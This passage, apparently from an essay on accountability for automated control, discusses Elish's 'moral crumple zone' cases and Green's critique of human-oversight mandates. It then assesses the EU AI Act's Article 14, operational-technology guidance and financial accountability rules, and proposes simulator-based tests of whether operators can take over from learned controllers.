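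Air France 447 is one of Elish's two main cases. She notes that American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus had begun replacing the airspeed sensors on this model. She also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands over to the pilot as specified, so a handover that goes badly can only count as the pilot's failure.

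Flight 447 fits Elish's idea imperfectly because the pilots had a good deal of control. A nose-down input almost a minute after the autopilot disconnected could still have saved the aircraft. Elish accepts that they had enough information to react, but argues that the system had left them badly placed to use it. This is a reasonable description of pilots who had never practised flying by hand at that height, but it is a weaker claim than saying they barely controlled the aircraft.

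In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused it. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.

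The conviction is not final. Both companies said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), and Airbus (2026) pointed out that the judgment contradicts the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. The phrase "solely and entirely" is also hard to reconcile with the official investigation, which found that the crew's responses contributed to the crash. France's main pilots' union took a more moderate position, objecting to putting responsibility *solely* on the pilots, according to LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*.

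This doesn't refute Elish, who wrote about public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Both companies had blamed pilot error throughout, much as her theory would predict. But the verdict shows that blame can shift away from the human operator, even if it takes 17 years. Flight 447 is also an unusual test because the pilots died and couldn't stand trial.

Another of Elish's examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its safety driver did face charges. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and Uber's system disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver, who had been looking down shortly before the impact, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She wasn't blameless, but her case fits Elish's argument more closely than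 the pilots' does.

The French court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Together the fines come to less than €2,000 for each person who died, so any deterrent has to come from the damage to the companies' reputations. The father in LatestLY's report wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time, but the case was against the companies, and a company can be held responsible without any particular person having to explain a decision.

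### Oversight as an excuse

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can itself cause harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment used in American courts and child welfare. Some policies restricted only decisions made "solely" by a machine, while stricter ones required "meaningful" human review.

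He argues first that most of the research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. He then argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm. The agency and its supplier can also leave the reviewer to take the blame, so the rules create the crumple zone before any accident happens.

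Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that a law protecting people only from fully automated decisions gives organisations an incentive to name a human reviewer, because they can then avoid the law whatever that person does. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Judges can therefore treat a decision as automated even if a human nominally reviewed it, but only once someone brings a case.

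One reply to Green is that a flawed check may still be better than none. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that human review helped.

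Whether this answers Green depends on what would have happened without the reviewers. If Michigan would have run the system anyway, the reviewers spared a lot of people. This is a realistic possibility, since Michigan did run it without them. But if the promise of a reviewer persuades a government to adopt such a system, the reviewer shares responsibility for the 440. Green doesn't propose simply removing the human check. He wants agencies to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

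He was writing about judges and social workers who decide individual cases, so his evidence may not apply to a control room. Some industries already do part of what he proposes. In Britain, the company running a large refinery has to send regulators a safety report showing that it has taken the necessary measures against major accidents. A regulator could use that report to ask for evidence that operators can catch a learned controller's mistakes.

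### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Under Article 14, companies must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and spot anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
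- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or ignore, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities cover most of the jobs in a decision loop, but the provider has to make them possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article is mainly about the system's design. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

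Article 14 therefore requires more than a person's presence, but it does not require proof that the person can do the job. A provider can supply a stop button and a good manual without anyone checking whether the operator on the night shift would press the button in time. The Citigroup trader, for example, had a button marked "Cancel all". A strict regulator could read "effectively" as requiring evidence of ability, but the text sets no test or pass mark.

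The duty concerning automation bias is probably the weakest, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, as Skitka's training experiment showed for omission errors. The article is strictest about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because a second person helped little in Skitka's crews.

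A stop button is not enough if it leaves the system in a dangerous state, as the cutout switches did on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. A provider would have to design both the button and the state the system is in after someone presses it.

### Which sectors it reaches

The Act makes AI high-risk in two main ways. One is a list of uses, which includes safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The other covers AI in products that already have EU safety laws, if the AI is a safety component (or the product itself) and the product needs an outside assessment. As adopted in 2024, the Act treated the five sectors as follows:

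| Sector | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Trains | Not directly; future rules under EU rail law must take it into account |
| Aircraft | Not directly; future rules under EU aviation law must take it into account |
| Refineries | Oil is not on the list, so only through product law, such as that on pressure equipment |
| Factories | Only through product law, mainly that on machinery |
| Trading | No; the financial uses on the list are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance |

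The gaps are wider than the table shows. The EU's main rail law excludes metros, where most driverless trains run. A program that chooses a furnace temperature to increase profit may not count as a safety component, particularly if a separate trip protects the furnace. The Act's introduction describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, so even an AI that controls the electricity grid's voltage from minute to minute might fall outside the definition.

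The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Most train protection systems, refinery trips and collision-avoidance systems work this way, as did the Knight program. Article 14 would apply to few of the failures that have made people worry about automated control.

These duties don't apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by then are generally exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. Industrial equipment often lasts for decades, so a controller installed in 2027 could remain exempt for a long time.

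### Guidance for operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025, covers more of industry but is not binding. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart wrote it with agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, so the guidance is relevant to refineries, factories and railways.

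The agencies advise operators to confirm that they need AI, to test it before connecting it to live equipment, and to keep people involved in critical decisions. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions and recommend ways to keep the plant running safely when the AI fails. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to work without it.

That warning makes the guidance more realistic about the operator than Article 14 is. The guidance treats the operator's ability as something that can decline, and a company that took the warning seriously would have to keep measuring that ability. But the guidance doesn't specify how quickly an operator must be able to take over or how often the company should test this, so a company could follow most of it by writing "human in the loop" into a procedure.

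### Named managers in trading

Financial regulators have gone furthest in naming the people who must answer for algorithms. In Britain, a bank or large trading firm must make a senior manager responsible for each main area of its business. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must also certify each year that the staff who approve trading algorithms, or judge whether the algorithms still comply with the rules, are fit for the job.

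A case from outside trading shows what "reasonable steps" can mean. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many couldn't use their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because, in the months before the move, he hadn't made sure the bank obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready.

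Making a manager responsible, rather than an overseer at a screen, deals better with the crumple zone because the manager had the time and power to act. But the 2024 penalties for Citigroup's mistaken order were against the company, not a manager. Managers can also show that they took reasonable steps by producing many approvals, so the rule may lead to paperwork instead of control.

American rules are about knowledge. Since 2017 FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has required the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm, and those who supervise that work day to day, to register as securities traders. They normally have to pass an exam, which can show that they know the trading rules but not that they could find and disconnect a faulty server a minute after the market opens.

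The EU's RTS 6 standard, which also contains its kill-switch rule, comes closer to testing performance. Firms must monitor their algorithms in real time, and the monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Staff only have to respond in a "timely" manner. That leaves the human response without a measurable standard, although at Knight staff noticed the problem almost at once and the delay came afterwards.

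### What a test of ability would look like

Some laws already require tests of what people actually do with equipment. US nuclear plant operators have to pass an operating test every year to keep their licences, much of it in a simulator. Aircraft makers have to show that everyone can get out of a new airliner design within 90 seconds with only half the exits available.

Gaube and colleagues offer a useful starting point for extending this to AI. They add to their conditions for catching errors that overseers need the right information, and the authority and skill to act on it. Sharma and Pursiainen mention a recent international specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, which covers similar requirements for the system itself, including how to transfer control and verify that people can control it.

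Furnace operators would again face unannounced faults in a simulator, this time with a pass mark. When a drifting temperature sensor makes the learned controller overheat the furnace, they would pass if they reached a safe state within the 20-minute time budget. Stopping unusual but correct actions would count against them, because otherwise they could pass by shutting the plant down at every surprise.

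To show with 95% confidence that a plant's crews succeed at least 90% of the time, the crews would need 29 successes in 29 representative trials. To show a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, they would need 299 successes in 299 trials. A company with several crews could run 29 trials in a year or two, but 299 is probably too many for one plant, so similar plants would have to pool their results. The regulator should also see the failures, because a company that could repeat the test until it passed would learn very little.

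A failed test should lead to changes in the system's design as well as the operator's training. If well-trained crews repeatedly need 30 minutes and the process allows 20, disciplining them won't make the furnace safer. The company would have to slow the process, give an earlier warning or add an automatic protection. If it chose the protection, whoever set the protection's limit and made sure that someone tested it would be answerable for the furnace.
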